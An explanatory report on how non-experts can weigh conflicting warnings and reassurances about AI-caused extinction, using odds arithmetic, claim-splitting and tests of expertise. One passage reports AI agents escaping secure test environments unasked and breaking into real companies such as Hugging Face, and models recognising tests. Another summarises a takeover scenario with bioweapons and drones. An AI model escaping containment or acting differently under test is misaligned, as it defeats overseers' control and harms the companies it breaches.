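# How outsiders can judge competing warnings about AI catastrophe when the evidence cannot be checked

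## The problem of judging a warning without its evidence

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) warn in public that it may cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Others with comparable knowledge of the field reply that it will not, or that the risk is too small to worry about. In this report, the first kind of claim is a warning and the second is a reassurance. Legislators, officials, journalists and citizens have to decide how far to believe each side, but most of them are outsiders, meaning that they lack the knowledge or the access to check the claims directly.

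Specialists had argued about the risk of AI catastrophe for years before the dispute reached the public in September 2026. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists similar figures that were already circulating: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a vaguer outcome. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at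 Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

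The people who reject all this are also prominent. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Amodei "deluded". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the extinction talk as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that many insiders sincerely believe it. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior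 Pentagon official spoke of a "doom loop".

None of these people can produce evidence that would settle the matter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, examines "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think extinction is a real possibility. The report traces this disagreement to different views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. All three questions concern systems that do not exist yet or that few people have seen.

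### Why outsiders cannot check the evidence

Evidence can be out of reach for four different reasons, and they call for different responses.

Some of the evidence is secret. AI developers know what safety problems arose while they built a model and how it performed on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that they leave much of this undisclosed. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. In principle, whoever holds this evidence can remedy the secrecy by publishing it or letting someone else examine it.

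Some of the evidence is hazardous to publish. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A full record of such a test might let an outsider check the finding, but it might also help a novice develop a weapon. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported in late 2026 pose the same difficulty. Such evidence should not be published, but someone the outsider trusts can inspect it in private, and some findings can be proved without revealing the dangerous part.

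Some of the evidence is an expert's tacit judgement, whose grounds the expert cannot fully set out. Researchers call a personal probability of AI catastrophe a "p(doom)", and Axios notes that inside a lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, so there is no documented evidence behind such a number. Constantin reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that in general the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Long experience may have taught senior staff something they find hard to put into words, but long immersion in one company's outlook could produce the same pattern. Experts can partly remedy the problem by spelling out as many of their reasons as possible and committing themselves to predictions about nearer events.

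Some of the evidence lies in the future. "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an AI system releasing biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. One of its authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, figures that Pinker (2026) cites in a long sceptical reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Disclosure rules cannot make evidence from 2030 available now. Outsiders can look for earlier signs that would make the forecast more or less believable, but they cannot check the event itself until it happens or fails to.

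A single warning usually faces more than one of these obstacles. Hubinger's figure concerns the next ten years, and it presumably draws on both what he has seen inside Anthropic and his own judgement. So the reason a speaker gives for not showing evidence may not cover the whole claim. Confidentiality, for example, can explain at most part of why a claim about 2035 comes without proof.

The proof may not exist, even inside the companies. Bengio and colleagues describe large gaps in what developers understand about their own models. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Tests before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards, and models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. If every company released its files, outsiders would learn a good deal about today's systems, but they would also find insiders disagreeing about what the evidence means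 for later ones.

### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider who cannot check a warning may ignore a true one (a false negative) or act on a false one (a false positive). Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, a bind that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma."

How much harm each error does depends on the setting. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) borrows two examples from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room goes to great lengths to avoid missing a heart attack and accepts a very high rate of false alarms. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts fewer innocent ones. Price concludes that the greater the potential damage from a catastrophe, the less probable the catastrophe has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

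His main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had foreseen the failure six months earlier, and on the eve of the launch they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Their managers first agreed with them, then gave way under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, asked NASA's engineers and got estimates of about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. An outsider who relied on the official figure would have been badly misled.

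Price acknowledges that *Challenger* is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part whose failure they predicted, and the launch was the next day. The link between today's AI researchers and a future system that might escape control is much looser. The engineers also had an institution with the authority to hear them, even though it failed. Another problem is that people remember *Challenger* because the warning came true. We hear little about launches that went well after someone objected, so the case shows that ignoring a warning can be disastrous but is little help in estimating how often warnings are right.

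Outsiders cannot avoid these problems by believing every warning, even when the stakes are extinction, because warnings compete. Marcus argues that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself highly dangerous. Anyone who believes him will want less alarm, and anyone who believes Hubinger will probably want more. Money, attention and legislative time are also limited. And if the standard for belief drops as the predicted catastrophe grows, a speaker can meet any standard by describing something worse. Price's rule does not go that far, since it concerns which risks to take seriously and leaves open which claims to believe.

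Believing no warning without proof is less cautious than it sounds, since an outsider who followed that rule would have sided with NASA's managers. It is also less neutral than it sounds, because anyone who sets a warning aside and carries on as before is acting as if the reassurance were true, and the outsider cannot check the reassurance either. Price makes a similar complaint about the journal *Nature*, which in 2023 described concerns about extinction as "fearmongering narratives". He takes no side on the risk itself, but objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the confidence that so large a danger would require.

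So the outsider has to decide which warnings to take seriously. Price's advice is to "listen to experts, insofar as you can tell who they are", but identifying the experts is the whole difficulty.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

One small piece of arithmetic helps with every task that an outsider faces here. It is a version of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 1% probability therefore has odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

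posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an outsider gave a claim before a new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds the outsider should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a warning that nobody can check, the observation is only that this speaker issued this warning at this time.

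Suppose an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 99 that some danger is real. A researcher then issues a warning, and the outsider judges that such a warning is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%.

The same calculation may be easier to believe in whole numbers. If 100 of 10,000 suspected dangers are real, and researchers warn about half of the real ones and a tenth of the others, they give 50 true warnings and 990 false ones. As before, 4.8% of the warnings are true. If researchers warned a tenth as often about both kinds, they would give 5 true warnings and 99 false ones, and the share would still be 4.8%, because it depends on the ratio of true warnings to false ones and not on how many there are.

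The warning is still probably false, by about twenty to one, so an expert's word is not nearly enough reason to believe it. But the danger is now almost five times as probable as it was before the warning, so the warning is worth remembering even though it is probably false. Whether a 4.8% chance justifies doing anything, and what, is a separate question that depends on how bad it would be to act on a false warning or ignore a true one.

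There is reason to doubt the numbers that go into this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that a medical test's likelihood ratio follows from how often the test comes back positive in sick patients and in healthy ones. A doctor can often look up those two rates, but no one has such a record for warnings of AI catastrophe. An outsider who thinks the ratio could be anything from 2 to 10 should use the whole range, which gives 2% to about 9% from a starting probability of 1%. People also start from different probabilities. Someone who begins at 10% and accepts the same ratio of five ends near 36%, so two reasonable people can agree on how much a warning should count and still disagree about the danger. Someone who begins at zero will not be moved by any warning, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero.

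If a speaker would issue the warning whether or not the danger were real, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and hearing the warning doesn't change the odds. Odds of 1 to 99 stay at 1 to 99. Even if the warning is eloquent, frightening and true, it doesn't help the outsider tell whether the danger is real.

The same reasoning applies to the charge that the warnings are hype. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* presents the extinction story as one that the industry has imposed on the public. If the company would have spread fear whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and the outsider returns to the prior odds. The danger is then no less likely than it seemed before the warning,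 so the charge doesn't justify moving from "they would say that anyway" to "so it is false".

Outsiders should ask what they would expect to see only if the charge of deliberate marketing were true. The sceptics disagree about whether talk of extinction is good marketing. Marcus holds that investors put in billions more each time someone warns of extinction, whereas LeCun told Forlini that such talk is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus also concedes that insiders mean what they say. This is evidence against deliberate marketing, but only weak evidence that the insiders are right, since sincere people can be mistaken.

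The same arithmetic applies to reassurances, but with a ratio below 1. Suppose a respected scientist is half as likely to dismiss the danger if it is real as if it is not. The odds of 5 to 99 left by the earlier warning then fall to 2.5 to 99, or a probability of about 2.5%, provided that the dismissal is separate evidence and not a reaction to the same facts. If the scientist would have dismissed the danger whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 5 to 99. The test for both LeCun's confidence and Hubinger's alarm is how much less likely each statement would have been if the speaker were wrong.

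The first step in answering that is to split a warning into claims that can be judged separately. The next steps are to compare the rival experts, decide how much their agreement counts, score their past forecasts, find substitutes when a forecast of catastrophe can't be scored in time, and weigh what each speaker stands to gain or lose. The remaining steps are to consider what can be inferred about evidence that its holders withhold, rely on reviewers who are allowed to see it, try these methods on the encryption warnings of late 2026, and decide what to do while doubt remains.

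## Splitting a warning into claims that can be judged separately

A public warning about AI usually contains more than one claim. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, for example, combined reports of what his colleagues had told him with predictions about machines that nobody has built. He is a good witness to those conversations, but he can't have observed the machines. An outsider who asks only whether to believe Coxon judges both together, and will probably trust him too much about the machines or too little about the conversations.

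Outsiders can judge a warning better if they classify each sentence by the kind of claim it makes. Six kinds cover almost everything people say in this debate.

| Kind of claim | Who is competent to make it | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker saw | The speaker | Documents, logs, a second witness |
| What colleagues believe | People who work among them, and above all the colleagues themselves | Colleagues' own statements, an anonymous staff survey |
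| What AI systems can do now | People who have tested the systems, inside or outside the company | A repeat of the test, records kept by anyone the system harmed |
| A forecast | Nobody by job title alone | The event, or nearer events that the same view predicts |
| A causal story of how the harm would happen | A specialist in each step, such as a microbiologist for a step that involves a virus | Examination of each step by those specialists |
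| A policy demand | People who know the law, economics and diplomacy involved, for its effects; citizens and their representatives, for whether it is worth the price | What the measure would achieve if the warning is true, and cost if it is false |

Some sentences contain two kinds of claim. The most common and most misleading are those that put a forecast inside a claim about experts, such as "Experts believe that AI could kill everyone." A reporter can confirm that the experts believe this by asking them, but that doesn't confirm the forecast. Words like "reckless" and "irresponsible" belong with the policy demands, because they depend on what the speaker thinks people ought to do.

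Forecasts need the most care. People who build a technology learn how it works and how fast it is improving, which matters to a forecast. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on governments, rival companies and luck. Insiders can also misjudge the technology itself. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

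### The September warnings, sentence by sentence

Coxon's warning, a thread of seven messages on X, contains very little about what he saw. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, and that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press had told him privately that they were afraid. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. She quoted another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing that was not already public. That is a fair criticism of the thread as an exposé, but it doesn't settle whether the other kinds of claim in the thread are true.

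Most of the thread concerns what colleagues believe. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that many at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but feel they must get there first because they trust no one else to act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger soon confirmed the main point, writing, "Jacob is correct here". His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, also confirmed it and explained that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals. There is some wider support as well. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately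 pacing" AI development. But people can want a slower pace without expecting extinction, and those who sign letters or post on X are self-selected. An anonymous survey with a known response rate would be a better check.

"Could" is also a weak word. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say that AI could kill everyone, so even if Coxon's sentence is confirmed, outsiders learn little about how high insiders think the risk is.

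Coxon's only claim about present systems was that everyone has seen the progress and that it is not slowing. Marks wrote more specifically that AIs from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, although no one had asked them to. Outsiders can check much of this because the hacked companies have their own records. One of them was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Forlini describes the break-in there by OpenAI's agents as a tangible example of AI going rogue. PBS reported that two companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

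Hubinger's most useful claim is also about the present. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Hardly anyone is better placed to know, since he leads the team that would need the plan, and Anthropic could refute him by publishing it. Marks wrote that developers hope to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Some people would call that a plan, but the two accounts are compatible if Hubinger meant a method with good reasons to think it will work.

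Both men's warnings depend on forecasts, and neither man claimed that today's models are about to kill anyone. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, but worried about what the technology might become if it began to improve itself. His figure of more than 10% is a forecast. Coxon predicted that there will "soon" be superhuman systems that can hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and said that no other human activity is as dangerous.

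Coxon did not explain how superhuman hacking would lead to everyone's death, and GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not either.

The thread ends with policy. Coxon thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made it more viable for US companies to agree to pace their work. He fears that preventing a global race may require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and he urges researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. Forlini's objection that Coxon never says what to do is therefore a little too strong. But Coxon doesn't say who would enforce a ban or how anyone would detect a breach, and three years of pretraining research would not make him an authority on either question.

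### Where Gary Marcus and the insiders disagree

Marcus sorted the claims in much the same way in his reply of 10 September. He wrote that some of what Coxon says is true and some is speculative, that Coxon is in a position to speak to some of it and not the rest, and that the media too rarely distinguish between them. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career. He accepted Coxon's testimony about what people at the two companies think, and took Hubinger's post as corroboration, but added that the view is presumably common there but not universal. He also agreed with Coxon that the companies are guilty of hubris.

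Marcus disagrees with them about what would happen next. He sees little reason to think that people at AI companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field. Suppose that machines were superintelligent, which he presumes will happen eventually, that they were trying to take over, which he doubts will be true any time soon, and that nobody could unplug them. Someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone on that side do it with any sophistication. He thinks they are imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing even the basics of war. The best attempt he has found is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he considers it weakest on this point.

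This criticism is correct about what Coxon and Hubinger posted, since neither gave a causal story. It is less convincing about everyone who shares their fear, because some have written such stories in detail. Pinker quotes the steps around the biological attack in "AI 2027". An AI first spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread unnoticed until almost everyone is infected. A chemical spray sets them off, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker finds this incredible, and many readers will agree, but the detail makes the story possible to test. A virologist can say whether an infection could spread unnoticed and then respond to a chemical trigger, and an engineer can say how fast anyone could build the factories.

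Each added step makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true exactly as told, so refuting one story does not refute the forecast. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, with three of those percentage points coming from engineered diseases. If a virologist showed that no such disease could work, the total would fall to about 7%, or by less if a hostile AI would turn to another method.

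A common answer to Marcus is that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that intelligence would give a superintelligence a similarly complete advantage over a civilisation, which Marcus doubts. Grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times in a game where both sides know what counts as winning, but no one has seen a superintelligence fight a civilisation. Marcus's own expertise does not settle the matter either, because a cognitive scientist has no more special authority on war than an AI researcher does.

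The two sides also disagree about the forecast, though less sharply than the headlines suggest. In the title of his reply, Marcus denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030. Hubinger could accept that title, because he puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at a little over 10% and so thinks it will probably not happen. They disagree about how far below 10% the figure should be. Marcus tells readers not to worry about the scenario but gives no number, so the size of the gap is unknown.

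A journalist who found ten more frightened insiders would therefore add evidence for a claim Marcus has already granted. It would be more useful to ask the insiders what sequence of events they have in mind, and to ask Marcus which step he thinks would fail.

His own claims need to be separated in the same way. He says investors put in billions more whenever someone predicts extinction. This is a claim about the past, and anyone can examine it without inside access by comparing the dates of the warnings and the funding rounds, though a match would not show that the warnings caused the investment. He also says machines will not try to take over any time soon, which is a forecast and as hard to check now as Hubinger's.

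### What a p(doom) leaves out

Forecasts of catastrophe often reach the public as a bare percentage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a wide range of these figures, the highest being 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. To interpret a figure, an outsider needs to know which outcome it covers, by what date, and on what conditions.

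One person's estimate can vary widely with the outcome in question. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an anonymous computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI company. The professor puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then at 85%. A reporter could truthfully give either figure as the professor's p(doom).

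Two people can also give the same probability for different outcomes. In *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, Bove (2023) reported Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take over and leave many or most people dead. Hinton also gives 10% to 20%, but for extinction. In September 2026, Semafor presented both men as backing the warning of extinction, although Christiano had spoken of an irreversible loss of control in which most people could die.

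Dates vary as much. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade. Hubinger said Coxon was correct, but gave a figure for the next ten years, to 2036. Pinker points out that Scott Alexander's estimate of extinction risk has no date.

Conditions are the easiest part of a warning to miss. In the statement Axios quotes, Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. The statement doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build it that way. Someone who thinks the condition has a 20% chance of being met, and that catastrophe would then be 50% likely, should report 10% for that route, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If one newspaper prints the 50% and another prints the 10%, the same person will seem to have changed their mind.

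To compare two figures, an outsider has to restate them for the same outcome, period and conditions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Like Hubinger's figure, this is an unconditional estimate of the chance of extinction, but it covers about 78 years and Hubinger's covers ten.

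The safest way to compare the two estimates is over the longer period. Anyone who gives extinction more than 10% by 2036 must also give it more than 10% by 2100, so Hubinger's estimate is at least three times as high as the median expert's. Comparing them over the shorter period requires an assumption about how the expert's 3% is spread over time. If it is spread evenly over the 78 years, only about 0.4% falls in any ten, and Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times as high. If the expert thought nearly all the danger lay in the coming decade, the gap is again about threefold. An outsider should report the threefold gap as certain and the larger one as a guess about what the expert had in mind. The tournament also took place almost four years before Hubinger's post, so some of the difference may come from developments in AI since then.

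Forecasts of different outcomes are harder to compare. Amodei's 25% looks more alarming than Hinton's range, but it is for a vaguer bad outcome than extinction. To compare the two, we would need to know what share of Amodei's bad outcomes end in extinction. If extinction counts as a form of disempowerment, the professor's figures imply a share of 25/85, or about 29%. Applying that share to Amodei's 25% gives an extinction risk of about 7%, which is below Hinton's range. There is no reason to think that Amodei holds the professor's view, but the calculation shows that Hinton's estimate of extinction risk could be higher than Amodei's. Only Amodei can say whether it is.

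The condition that matters most to legislators is whether the figure already allows for what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expected a mission to divert it, the probability of an impact might be close to zero, but the mission would still be necessary. With AI, even "doing nothing" is hard to define, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A legislator should therefore ask for two probabilities, one with the proposed measure and one without it, to see how much the measure would be expected to reduce the risk.

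### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are so unreliable that governments should not use them, and clearer definitions would not satisfy them. They say that probabilities have no authority by themselves, and that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject. They see only three ways a forecaster could supply one.

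Induction means estimating a risk by counting past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

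Deduction means calculating the risk from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can use thousands of small impacts and some physics to work out how often a large one should occur. The unknowns with AI concern technical progress and government, and there is no accepted model of either.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, AI experts' estimates of the risk ranged from 0.25% at the 25th percentile to 12% at the 75th. Among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, the median was 0.38% and the 75th percentile was 1%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found the same kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in. They also doubt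 that past forecasting success can show whom to trust about such a rare event. And they suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

Much of this is hard to deny, and some people who worry about AI catastrophe concede it. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. The anonymous professor admitted that the evidence for AI risk is weaker and more speculative than the evidence that usually justifies expensive policies. An official who cites "a 10% risk of extinction" as if it were a measurement is making a mistake.

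Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, points out that people who refuse to give a number still fall back on words such as "unlikely", which might mean 5% or 25%. A probability is not meant to show how much evidence lies behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. Outsiders therefore have to ask separately how much the speaker knows. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object to basing policy on these particular ones.

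The stronger reply is that a decision about a safety measure can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the expected saving is p × 0.5 × $1 trillion, which equals the cost when p is 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure because the danger is too remote is acting as if p were below 0.2%.

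Supporters of this calculation sometimes overstate what it shows. The government may have rejected the measure because it doubts that the measure would work, or thinks it would do harm, in which case its refusal implies nothing about p. The calculation also adds no evidence for anyone's p(doom), because the 0.2% comes entirely from the measure's cost, its effect and the damage at stake. And a large enough estimate of the damage would justify any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object to that, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

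The threshold shows when the disputed numbers matter. Suppose credible estimates of this catastrophe run from 0.4% to 3%, roughly the gap between the two groups' medians in the tournament. The $1 billion measure is then worth buying on every estimate, so there is no need to decide who is right. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2%, which is inside the range, and the decision would depend on which estimate is right, which nobody can verify.

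Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well when precautions impose little burden. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their argument is weaker when they claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no reference class and no accepted model. Another reader of their essay asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides' forecasts, and it does. They reply in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for most legislation, but it cannot show that the warnings are false, and if they are true, unrestricted development also imposes a danger on people who never agreed to it.

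## Comparing rival experts without sharing their knowledge

Outsiders can check some parts of a warning against records or by repeating tests, but the rest is usually a forecast, and eminent experts contradict each other about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, and few legislators or journalists could follow a technical argument between them.

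The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named this the novice/two-expert problem. He asked whether people who will remain novices can be justified in trusting one of two conflicting experts more than the other. Scientists can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own. Novices have no opinions on the subject, or none that they would rely on. Goldman compares them to jurors who hear two eyewitnesses disagree. The jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same job for people who claim special knowledge:

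- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees, posts and prizes
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Agreement, interests and track records each raise enough difficulties to need separate treatment. Outsiders usually encounter arguments and appraisals first, in an interview or at a hearing.

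### Following an argument and judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion. In one, direct justification, the novice sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This is rare when experts disagree, because much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning a novice cannot check it from personal knowledge. An outsider can understand the sentence "models often recognise when someone is testing them" without knowing whether the experiments behind it were sound, or what they imply about systems that nobody has built.

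In indirect justification, the novice judges the arguer. Suppose one expert answers all of the other's objections, but the other never answers the first expert's. Although the novice cannot tell whether the answers are correct, the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman considers this a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He gives much less weight to how quick and smooth the answers are, since coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly.

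This reasoning goes from an expert's performance to their knowledge, and then from their knowledge to the truth of their claims. The first step is weak, and with AI catastrophe the second is too. Patients can eventually confirm that doctors who know more medicine give better diagnoses, but nobody has shown that people who know more about machine learning give better forecasts of human extinction.

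### What credentials certify

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. Trainees earn one by mastering the methods that established authorities consider basic and accepting what those authorities regard as fundamental facts. A doctorate is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which has many credentials but whose expertise Dawes found scientifically doubtful. Thomas Grundmann gives a more extreme example in a later chapter, *Experts*. The phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because nobody can read a personality from the shape of a skull, yet people successfully taught phrenology.

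Goldman's solution is to trace credentials back to people whose results anyone can see. If a few people repeatedly give right answers that others could not have guessed, novices have reason to trust them and the people they train and recommend. The Turing Award does well by this standard, because anyone who has used a chatbot can see that the winners' line of research works. But these results support trust in the winners' knowledge of how to build AI, and give no similar support to their views about whether it will kill everyone.

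Fame is a weaker reason to trust an expert than a prize is. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes "mutual legitimation", in which experts gain authority when the media quote them and news outlets gain authority by quoting experts. He adds that journalists often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them. An outsider who trusts a scientist for being on television often may therefore be relying on a producer who couldn't assess the scientist's claims either.

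Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she uses the example of global warming to argue that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge whom to believe. She sets out three tests for individual scientists.

Anderson ranks people by their expertise in a field. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or a distant professional qualification, and then by scientists with doctorates in other fields. Above them are outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging a field's use of statistics, and then people with a doctorate in the field itself. She gives the most weight to the top three groups: active researchers in the field, researchers whose findings others build on, and leaders who have opened up new lines of work or won major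 prizes.

Her test of honesty looks for conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data, misleading statements and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

The third test, which she calls epistemic responsibility, concerns how scientists respond to criticism. Scientists do badly on it if they avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share data, habitually go to the press before their colleagues, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the original claim. A layperson with no knowledge of fossils can see that this is not an answer. If the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles, that would at least have responded to the evidence, whether or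 not it was true.

Anderson's last step is to look for a consensus among the scientists who pass. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until one forms. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but it does not help a legislator who has to vote on a bill next month.

### Hinton and LeCun by these tests

Hinton and LeCun are both on the top rung of Anderson's ladder. Hinton's Nobel prize was not for studying catastrophes, so it gives outsiders little reason to trust him over LeCun on this question.

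Their ranking depends on which field is relevant. If it is alignment, full-time alignment researchers such as Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano probably outrank them both. If the question is whether an engineered disease could infect everyone unnoticed, all four belong with the scientists from other fields. There is no recognised discipline of AI catastrophe whose members could decide which ranking to use. Alignment has researchers and publications, but no degree or licence certifies skill at forecasting extinction, and prizes cannot identify good forecasters because there has been no correct forecast to reward.

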